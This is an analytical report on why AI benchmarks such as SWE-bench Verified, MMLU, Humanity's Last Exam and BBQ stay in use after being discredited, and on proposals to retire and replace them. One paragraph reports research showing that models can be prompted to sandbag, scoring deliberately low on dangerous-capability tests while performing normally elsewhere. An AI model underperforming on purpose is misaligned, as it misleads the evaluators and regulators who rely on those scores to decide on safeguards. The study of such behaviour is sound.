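Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used neither test in its launches that summer and autumn. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, July 2026) compares Cognition's new model with rivals on three benchmarks, one of them a multilingual relative of SWE-bench. The main table in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 24 November 2026) compares eight models on five benchmarks, again without Verified or Pro. It includes models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Cognition chose the tests, so the table is evidence only of Cognition's own practice.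 The latest confirmed report of either test by a leading developer is from June 2026, though there may be later ones.

Independent evaluators responded differently. Vals AI archived SWE-bench Verified and no longer runs it on new models, but it cites saturation rather than bad tests or leaked answers. The top three scores on 1 September were 97.0, 96.4 and 96.2 per cent. Epoch AI kept its page for the benchmark and added the label "Flawed". It had finished a major upgrade of its testing system on 12 February, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement.

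Epoch AI also points out that developers had not all been running the same problems. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Most of the missing problems would not run reliably on the testers' systems. The omissions probably changed scores very little, but a buyer comparing two headline figures would not have known about them.

The date when SWE-bench Verified was discredited is debatable. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that peer-reviewed work had pointed out contamination and wrong answers in such benchmarks for years before OpenAI acted. OpenAI itself only predicted contamination in August 2024. The audit of February 2026 clearly demonstrated it, so that is the latest reasonable date. If we count from the 2024 warning, OpenAI took 18 months to stop using the benchmark.

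### How to tell when a benchmark is saturated

Vals AI dropped SWE-bench Verified because the best models' scores had bunched together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this bunching on 60 text benchmarks with a saturation index from 0 to 1. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in those scores.

Let *s*₁ be the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best, and *n* the number of questions. The uncertainty of the gap is

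SE = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*}

and the index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Their example is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best model scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth 98.2 per cent.

- The square root of 500 is about 22.4.
- SE = √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4], or about 0.034.
- *R* = 0.010 / 0.034, or about 0.30.
- *S* = exp(−0.087), or about 0.92.

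Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

Taking the square root of *n* is unusual. A standard calculation would divide by all 500 questions, giving an SE of 0.007, an *R* of 1.4 and an index of only 0.14, which would move MATH-500 from the highest category to the second lowest. The researchers used the square root to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. When they tested the standard calculation, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3 per cent stayed in the same category. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated. By either method, the gap between the first and fifth models on MATH-500 is smaller than the 1.96 standard errors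 that statisticians usually require before they call two scores different.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in an analysis of all the factors together.

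Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, and a comparison of four with 56 could easily miss a real effect. The result would be important if it held up, because secrecy is an obvious defence against contamination.

A saturated benchmark is not necessarily flawed, but 40 of the study's 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as leaked questions, wrong answers or ambiguous wording. The researchers were looking for benchmarks in active use, and they included one from developers' reports only if it appeared in at least five. A benchmark can evidently have well-known flaws and be in regular use, though the study does not record which came first. The flawed benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9 for the rest, so critics had had longer to examine them.

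### What developers put in their announcements

Most benchmarks disappear from announcements without anyone retiring them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 per cent in only one release. About 72 per cent were no more than three years old.

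A few tests last much longer. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 covering subjects from mathematics to law, was still the tenth most popular benchmark in 2025, although its errors were well known by then. Baack and colleagues cite work by Gema and colleagues, first posted in June 2024, which found many mistakes, including errors in the answer key.

MMLU's popularity depended on the kind of developer. It ranked first for fully open-source models and sixth for open-weight ones, which anyone can download, but only 35th for closed models such as OpenAI's. But MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU questions into other languages, ranked eighth for closed models, so their developers were still using those questions. Any wrong answers in MMLU's key will also be in MMMLU's unless the translators corrected them.

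It is hard to tell when developers stopped reporting MMLU because other tests have similar names. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists older tests that developers reported with recent models. It lists "MMLU" for at least seven releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek between August 2025 and February 2026. It lists MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options, separately for GPT-5.4, but does not make clear whether "MMLU" includes MMMLU, the translated version. Most of the seven are closed models, for which MMMLU was far more popular than the original, so several of the entries probably refer to MMMLU. Other developers have clearly moved to the harder version. For instance, the results table in Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* specifies MMLU Pro.

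Desai and colleagues also examined whether benchmarks measure what their makers intended. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two tests both measure social bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. But the accuracy rankings on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, had an average correlation with rankings on reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than with rankings on other bias tests. The result held for both older and newer models.

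Burnell and colleagues had noticed the same thing about BBQ in 2023. But BBQ was the only bias test that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The correlation means that a good BBQ score could reflect strong reasoning instead of fair treatment, and a reader who sees no other bias test cannot tell which. BBQ may still measure bias, because the other bias tests might be the flawed ones.

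### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to stay difficult longer than MMLU had. It has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, about 41 per cent of them in mathematics. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set.

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 per cent of them, plus or minus 3.7 points. Baack and colleagues put chemistry at 7 per cent of the exam, and biology and medicine at 11 per cent, so the finding covers at most about 130 questions, or 5 per cent of the total. This is a serious defect in a test of how well a model understands chemistry, but it has a limited effect on the overall score unless the other subjects have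 similar error rates.

Developers kept using the exam, and more than 60 per cent of its mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the FutureHouse review in July. Steady use would have put a little under half of them there, since the exam was available for about eleven months of that year and only five came after July. Its use was evidently still growing. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but there is no sign in the figures that the review drove developers away.

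Scores have risen quickly since then. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 59.0 per cent without tools and 64.5 per cent with them. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Tools can add several points, so the 8 and 74.2 per cent scores are not quite comparable.

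The exam's makers have issued HLE-Diamond, a refined, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it. But the original exam stayed in use, and Anthropic was still advertising a score on it the following month.

Despite its errors, the exam still separated the leading models when Akhtar and colleagues studied it. The top five models were 11.4 points apart, and the exam's saturation index was 0.22. A developer who only wants to show that a new model beats its rivals can still use a test with a partly wrong answer key, so saturation is a more pressing reason to drop a benchmark than errors are.

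### Six retirement lags

The table counts whole calendar months. For tests that nobody has formally retired, it gives the time up to December 2026, marked with a plus sign.

| Benchmark | Discredit date | Latest confirmed headline use | Lag to that use | Formal retirement | Lag to formal retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (original) | July 2024 | Not dated | Not dated | August 2024, replaced by Verified | 1 |
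| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 at the latest | June 2026, Anthropic | 4+ | February 2026, by OpenAI | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | February 2026 | June 2026, Anthropic | 4+ | July 2026, by OpenAI | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | July 2025 | November 2026, Anthropic | 16+ | None known | 17+ |
| MMLU | June 2024 | 2025, or February 2026 if the later "MMLU" entries mean the original | 7+ or 20+ | None known | 30+ |
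| BBQ | 2023, counted from December | February 2026, Anthropic | 26+ | None known | 36+ |

Three of the six benchmarks were formally retired, on average two months after their flaws were shown. That average makes the field look quicker to correct itself than it is, because it leaves out the three benchmarks that have not been retired. Including their lags so far raises the average to nearly 15 months, which is still too low because those lags have not ended.

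Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored. Suppose critics discredit ten benchmarks on the same day. Developers drop five of them after three months and the other five after five years, so the true average is 31.5 months. A researcher who looks after one year and counts only the finished cases will get an average of three months, because the slow cases are still unfinished. This error is especially likely with AI benchmarks because most are so young. A test that came out in 2024 cannot yet have stayed in use for five years after its flaws were shown.

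A safer summary is that three of the six tests were formally retired within five months, while the other three have gone at least 17 months without a formal retirement. Even this rests on thin evidence, because the three quick retirements all involve versions of SWE-bench and OpenAI took part in each, so they are closer to one example than three. SWE-bench Verified has a lag of zero because OpenAI published its audit and stopped using the test on the same day. Counting from OpenAI's 2024 warning instead would make that lag 18 months and raise the average for the three retired tests from two months to eight.

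The six benchmarks are also famous and have been audited, so they are a poor guide to the many benchmarks that appear in only one announcement and whose flaws may never be found.

None of the six benchmarks has a firm date for the end of its working use. OpenAI could stop relying on SWE-bench Verified in a day, but it could not make Anthropic stop, and Anthropic published a score of 95.5 per cent on it less than four months later.

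## Why do developers keep reporting flawed benchmarks?

When Anthropic published its SWE-bench Verified score in June 2026, readers could compare it with almost two years of earlier scores. A new benchmark, however well made, has no earlier scores for comparison. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that a widely used benchmark is hard to stop using because people want to compare new models with old ones.

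Researchers said much the same in interviews for *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The 19 interviewees, all in the United States, had used benchmarks at work or had decided against them. A doctoral student valued shared benchmarks because "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". The leader of an AI team said journals and conferences would not publish a paper whose method failed to beat the benchmark.

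### The cost of switching alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either an old, flawed benchmark or a new, better one for their next launch. Each gains 4 points if both choose the same benchmark, because buyers can then compare the two models. Choosing the old benchmark adds 2 points because buyers can compare the model with earlier ones, and choosing the new benchmark adds 3 because buyers learn more from it.

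| | B reports the old test | B reports the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the old test | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 3 |
| A reports the new test | A 3, B 2 | A 7, B 7 |

Both developers would be better off if they both used the new test. But if they start on the old one, a developer that switches alone drops from 6 points to 3. If A thinks B will switch with probability *p*, A expects 3 + 4*p* points from switching and 6 − 4*p* from staying, so it should switch only if *p* is above 37.5 per cent.

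This problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement. Once both developers had dropped the old test, neither would want to go back to it, so a public announcement they both found credible might be enough to get them to drop it.

Developers can also report both tests. In the example, that earns 9 points whatever the rival does, minus the cost of running a second test. Anthropic reported both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. Reporting both makes it easy to add a better test, but leaves developers no reason to drop the worse one.

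The wish to compare models can't explain every benchmark developers report, since most of the benchmarks in their 2025 announcements were reported by only one company. It matters most for the few well-known tests.

### Scores as advertising

Companies use benchmark scores to impress customers, investors and other researchers, according to The Markup. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a Gemini model had scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU and was the first to beat human experts on it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon advertised a score of about 82 for Llama.

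A developer that drops a test weakens its own earlier claims based on it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little incentive to retire tests that make their models look superior. Benchmark makers may also resist, to protect their past work and reputations.

Flattering scores make the switch in the example harder. Suppose A leads on the old test, and this lead is worth 2 extra points to A when both developers report that test. A now gets 8 points if both stay and 7 if both move, so it would no longer propose the move. It would still switch if B were certain to, but when B's choice is uncertain, A now needs a 50 per cent chance that B will switch, up from 37.5 per cent.

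Outsiders often can't tell how much a score overstates a model's ability. Eriksson and colleagues cite a review of 24 leading language-model benchmarks that found only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. In another study they cite, only 9 of 30 models came with any report of overlap between training and test data. Outsiders can sometimes find the overlap themselves. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

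Experienced buyers may give little weight to the advertising. A software developer told Hardy and colleagues that he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. But a research engineer in the same study said a very poor score could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. The sample is too small to show which experience is more typical.

Self-interest can also lead developers to expose a bad benchmark, because a developer that is losing on it has a good reason to look for its faults. OpenAI was losing on SWE-bench Pro when it criticised the benchmark. A saturated benchmark also soon stops making any developer stand out, because rivals reach nearly the same score.

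### Nobody can withdraw a test for everyone

No one can abolish a benchmark the way Parliament abolished trial by battle. Once a benchmark's questions are on a public website, anyone can copy and run them. Its makers can post a warning or release a corrected version, but they can't recall the copies. Some makers have run out of money or moved on to other work, so no one is left to post a warning.

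Other organisations can make an old test less attractive, as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI did when they dropped versions of SWE-bench. Conference organisers could reject papers that rely on a discredited test. But they all control only their own rankings or publications, so a developer can still put the score in a launch announcement.

### Do laws keep old tests in use?

A law that named a benchmark could keep it in use long after researchers had stopped trusting it. The EU's AI Act mostly avoids this, because its rules on systemic risk refer to benchmarks without naming any.

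The firmest number in those rules is a limit on training computation. Under the European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024), officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission must amend this threshold and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technical progress makes it necessary. That wording clearly allows the Commission to add a benchmark, but it is less clear whether the Commission can remove one.

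The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also favours up-to-date tests. Signatories accept that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", though they may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. They must also try to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training.

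One exemption in the code could let developers keep relying on old benchmarks. The code normally requires outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that this depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Suppose the compliant model scores 97 on a saturated benchmark and a much more capable model scores 98. The scores are comparable only because neither model could score much higher. The general duty to use state-of-the-art methods should stop a developer from relying on such a benchmark, but only if the Commission checks.

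Developers don't have to sign the code and may show that they comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to start only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will interpret these provisions.

Companies' safety policies could also keep old tests in use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that regulators should require developers of the most advanced models to publish such policies. If a policy names a benchmark, the company has to amend a public promise before dropping the test. But relying on a test for safety can lead a company to examine it more closely, as OpenAI did with the original SWE-bench.

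### When a flawed test is still useful

Many of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks to compare versions of the same model. A research scientist said that colleagues had looked for a mistake after a score fell, and that some had worked late to replace the faulty version before release. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is worth tracking from week to week but is a poor way to judge which of two people is healthier.

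Many flaws do little harm to this kind of comparison. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, it is wrong for both versions of the model. Suppose the old version scores 80 and the new one 60. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. A fall of 20 points therefore almost certainly means something has gone wrong, but a fall from 80 to 77 could easily be chance.

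A flawed test can also rank models that are far apart. On the tax test described earlier, 20 of the 100 answers had leaked. The leak can add at most 20 points to a model's score, so a model that leads by more than 20 must be better on unseen questions too.

A high score on an imperfect test may show that a task is solved if the test's faults can only lower scores, but it shows much less if they can raise them. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that was very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition, and the model had learned to look for the drain. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20 per cent.

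These uses all depend on knowing roughly what is wrong with the test and whether it makes scores too high or too low. An old score is useful to readers if the developer reports that information with it, but a developer that headlines the score without it is asking readers to trust a number it may know to be wrong.

### When the score supports a safety claim

Tolerating a benchmark's flaws is much harder to justify when a company uses a score to claim that a model is safe. That claim is about what the model itself can do, so knowing that another model would do worse helps little.

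Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. Its new model can complete 60 per cent of them, but a quarter of the automatic checks reject correct work. The model scores 45 per cent, so the company releases it without the safeguards. A rival model would also lose about a quarter of its score, so the test might still rank the two correctly.

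Developers could also lower such a score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it to win approval for a product.

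High scores on safety tests can mislead too. Ren and colleagues found that many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability, so a better score may show only that the model has become more capable. They call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". The bias test BBQ may have the same problem, since its rankings resemble those of reasoning tests.

People who worked on products and policy told Hardy and colleagues that they needed to know a model's absolute abilities, which public benchmarks rarely showed. They added tests by human users, or built their own benchmarks around how people would use the product. One said he became very nervous when coworkers wanted to launch something because of a benchmark.

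### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal way to retire benchmarks, which they call deprecation. They give seven reasons for doing it.

| Reason | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best scores are so near the ceiling that they reveal little about further progress | MMLU |
| Contamination | Models have memorised some of the test | Leaked questions and answers |
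| Statistical bias | A model can score well by exploiting an unbalanced set of answers | If 95 of 100 cases are harmless, a model that always answers "harmless" scores 95 |
| Many marking errors | The answer key is often wrong | Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the MMLU virology questions they checked |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it | Making words from jumbled letters |
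| Invalidated assumptions | The test no longer resembles the way people use models | Finding one fact in a long text, when users need several facts and some reasoning |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Labels that reflect outdated social conventions |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds for any of these. They want precedent to build up from individual decisions, much as it does in case law. That leaves room for evaluators' judgement, but also plenty for a benchmark's defenders to argue about. For example, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 per cent of MMLU questions had errors, and the framework doesn't settle whether that is too many.

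The procedure has three phases. In the first, assessment, the benchmark's makers or an outside body regularly review its scores and published criticism and ask its users for their views. If an outside body is in charge, it should consult the makers, let them appeal and have independent experts review the decision.

The second phase is a public report that explains the decision and how to interpret old scores, sets a timetable, and recommends a replacement if there is one. It also lets researchers keep using the test for approved purposes, such as studying benchmarks themselves.

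In the third phase, notification, whoever is retiring the benchmark announces the retirement where the makers first published the benchmark, marks it clearly as retired in catalogues, and contacts its most important users. San Joaquin and colleagues compare this to how journals retract articles. They also want every version of a benchmark to have its own permanent identifier, so that nobody mistakes a score on the old version for one on the new.

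Partial retirement suits benchmarks with faults that can be repaired, for instance by deleting leaked questions or correcting a few answers. If the task has become irrelevant or the design rests on a false assumption, the whole benchmark usually has to be retired.

The paper illustrates this with a fictional report on the original SWE-bench that uses real evidence of the benchmark's flaws. In the report, an unnamed public institution announces in May 2025 that it will partially retire the benchmark that November, and tells developers to switch to SWE-bench Verified. In reality, OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had replaced the test nine months before that announcement, and OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after the fictional deadline. Six months' notice is a long time for a coding benchmark, though it may be reasonable for a medical standard.

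Under the proposal, a government safety institute could put a benchmark on a list of retired tests if its makers don't respond to a request to retire it. In an urgent case, the institute could list the benchmark first and hear an appeal afterwards. In the EU, the AI Office would keep a list for dangerous subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Developers selling models in Europe would have to update their published test results by a deadline set by the Office.

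San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that authorities could block access to models that developers have tested on retired benchmarks. This seems too harsh, since running an old test does no harm if the developer also runs a good one. Blocking access could also encourage developers to publish fewer results. A better rule would let them report any score but stop them from citing a retired test as evidence of safety. The paper's recommendation that lists depend on context would allow that.

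It is unclear whether any public body has adopted the framework. OpenAI's withdrawals had some of the framework's features, since OpenAI published its reasons and recommended a replacement when it dropped Verified, but those withdrawals applied only to OpenAI.

### Who could retire a benchmark now?

The AI Office is the obvious candidate to retire benchmarks in Europe because the Commission already has to keep the AI Act's benchmarks up to date. A decision that a test is no longer state of the art would matter to every developer that follows the code, even if the Commission never published a formal list of retired tests.

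In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let it test their models before release, according to the CHRO Association. CAISI could probably publish a list of tests it no longer trusts without a new law, and the companies would have reason to pay attention.

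Industry could also retire flawed benchmarks itself. MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard benchmarks, published a trial safety benchmark in 2024 and rated five of 14 leading chatbots "High Risk", but did not reveal which ones. A group reluctant to embarrass developers over their models might also hesitate to condemn a test on which those developers are doing well.

Congress is considering a stronger authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

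The proposals differ over who would do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and say the bill can adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would both leave the testing to independent organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

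Who runs the tests would affect how quickly a bad benchmark is dropped. A government team that ran its own tests could replace a benchmark as soon as it found a serious fault. If several private organisations did the testing, the regulator would have to make sure they all stopped using it, especially if developers could choose the organisation with the easiest tests. But competing testers might find faults that a single government team missed.

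Either arrangement would need enough skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a separate proposal, warns that a testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. It also says the government might be able to test faster and more independently than private assessors, because only about five companies are developing the most advanced models.

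Hashim and colleagues mention no power to retire benchmarks in any of the three bills. A regulator that ran evaluations would still have to decide which tests to accept. A test it rejected would lose much of its value as evidence of safety, though developers could go on advertising their scores on it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. OpenAI introduced and abandoned SWE-bench Verified in about the same time, so a regulator that chose its tests on the day the bill passed might have to replace some of them before most of the measures took effect.

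## Do credible replacements for flawed benchmarks exist?

A dropped benchmark usually needs a replacement, and the new test can prove as flawed as the old one, as SWE-bench Pro did. Researchers have proposed or built tests that avoid particular faults of older benchmarks, but none is yet good enough for every purpose.

### Four conditions for a replacement

A replacement has to measure the ability people care about. A test of accounting, for example, should use tasks that resemble an accountant's work, and its marking should separate good work from bad. A replacement also has to resist gaming. To check it, outsiders must at least be able to see how its makers chose the questions and marked the answers. Finally, it has to be cheap enough to run on every important new model and to renew when its questions leak.

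These conditions conflict. Publishing every question lets outsiders find mistakes in the answer key, but it also lets the questions into training data. Experts can judge a long piece of work better than a program can, but they charge for their time.

| Candidate | Measures the intended ability | Resists gaming | Outsiders can check it | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work tasks marked by experts | Well, for self-contained tasks | Fairly well | In part | Expensive to mark |
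| Hidden questions | Depends on the questions | Well, until they leak | In part | Yes |
| Supervised examinations | Depends on the questions | Well in theory | Well, after a delay | Unknown |
| Unsolved problems | Well, for research | Very well | Very well | Cheap to mark, hard to write |
| Trials in real workplaces | Very well | Fairly well | Poorly | No |
| Repeated testing | Well, for reliability | Depends on the questions | Depends on the questions | Several times the cost of one run |

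### Work that experts mark

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to test models on work that people are paid to do. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half the tasks.

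Experts can recognise a good answer that nobody expected, unlike the automatic tests in SWE-bench. In GDPval, however, experts reached the same verdict only about 71 per cent of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a shared bias such as a liking for polished formatting. OpenAI built an automatic marker to save money, but it agreed with the experts slightly less often than they agreed with each other.

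OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, so outsiders can inspect a sample. OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sells some of the models that GDPval compares, although a model from its rival Anthropic came top in those first results. A more basic limitation is that the model gets complete instructions and makes one attempt, whereas much of the difficulty at work is finding out what the client wants.

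Experts who already judge people's work can sometimes judge AI work too. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the students. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, conference prizes and short-story competitions. Outsiders have good reason to trust judges whose standards developed over decades of marking people's work. However, such contests are infrequent and set few problems, so they can show that a model is very good but rarely which of two similar models is better.

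CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, goes further and tests AI in real settings "where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded". It also collects earlier experiments of this kind, including one in which an Epoch AI employee tried to get AI to do parts of his job, such as rebuilding the interactive web page for a complicated economic model and turning a dataset into a publishable article. An employer would learn more from that than from another multiple-choice score. But workplaces change, so a trial is hard to repeat months later on a different model. Trials like these are better for checking whether a high benchmark score reflects practical ability than for ranking models.

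### Hidden questions

An easier defence against gaming is to keep the questions secret. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the marking rules. The design is the account of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so.

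The SAT, the American college admission test, already works roughly like this. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software on images that the vendors never see and publishes detailed results.

Some economic theory supports secrecy. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer and colleagues (2018) in which an employer rewards a worker for several tasks but hides how much each one counts, so the worker spreads his effort instead of concentrating on whichever task pays best. Hiding the weights can beat the best open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks he finds easy. We can only guess whether AI developers resemble that worker, since a large company can take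 the risk of concentrating on one famous benchmark.

A hidden AI benchmark is also harder to keep secret than the SAT. A student remembers a few questions at most, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send every question to the developer's computers. The developer could keep the questions and train the next model on them. So the test may stay secret only until its first use, unless the developer promises to delete the questions or lets the evaluator run the model elsewhere.

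Evaluators can look for leaks by publishing some questions, hiding the rest and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. Suppose a model gets 95 per cent on 100 public questions and 85 per cent on 400 private ones of the same difficulty. The standard error of that 10-point gap is about 2.8 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the model has probably seen the public questions. A 3-point gap could easily be chance. The comparison also fails if the private questions have leaked, because both scores will then rise together.

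Secrecy makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them. Truong and colleagues also warn that a company running a private benchmark may sell services to the developers it ranks. Publishing the benchmark's design helps with that conflict of interest, but outsiders still have to take someone's word about the questions.

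### Supervised examinations

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing the need for trust by running tests like professional examinations. In its system, PeerBench, a network of reviewers writes secret questions, and every model answers them in the same sealed computing environment. The system replaces a fixed share of the questions each round. It publishes the old ones, which can't then be used for new scores.

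Before the test, the reviewers also publish a hash of each question and answer, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When they later reveal some of the questions, outsiders can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody rewrote those questions after seeing the results. Outsiders can check the answer key then too, but the scores will already have been public for a while.

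PeerBench's design meets the second and third conditions better than an ordinary private test does. But it exists only as a prototype, and its designers offer it as a supplement to open benchmarks, "not a replacement". It depends on people continuing to write good questions and on developers allowing their most valuable models to run in an environment they don't control. The hashes prove that a question is unchanged but can't show whether it was a good one.

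### Problems that nobody has solved

An examiner can also avoid leaked answers by asking questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems does this with mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knew one when Epoch AI wrote the test.

A solution to one of these problems is worth having whatever it implies about the model's other abilities, so the usual worry about what a score means largely disappears. Outsiders can run the checking program themselves. Suitable problems are hard to find, though, because most open questions in mathematics have no automatic way to check an answer. Epoch AI also concedes that the results may not produce a simple accuracy score. If three models solve nothing, the test doesn't show which is best.

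Each problem also works properly only once, because a published solution can enter the training data of every later model. Models may use up the supply of unsolved problems quickly. In 2026 AI helped settle the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous questions in mathematics.

Optimisation tasks last longer because they have no final answer. AlgoTune, which Epoch AI recommends, measures how much a model can speed up standard numerical programs, and someone can usually find a slightly faster version.

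### Asking the same thing again

Models that can prove new theorems still make mistakes on tasks most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) measured how often. Their benchmark, made at Google, has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each question to 18 models, six times per model.

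The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that a model would answer each of the four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent.

If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

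C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly, or 96 per cent, but its score for the family is only 5/15, or 33 per cent.

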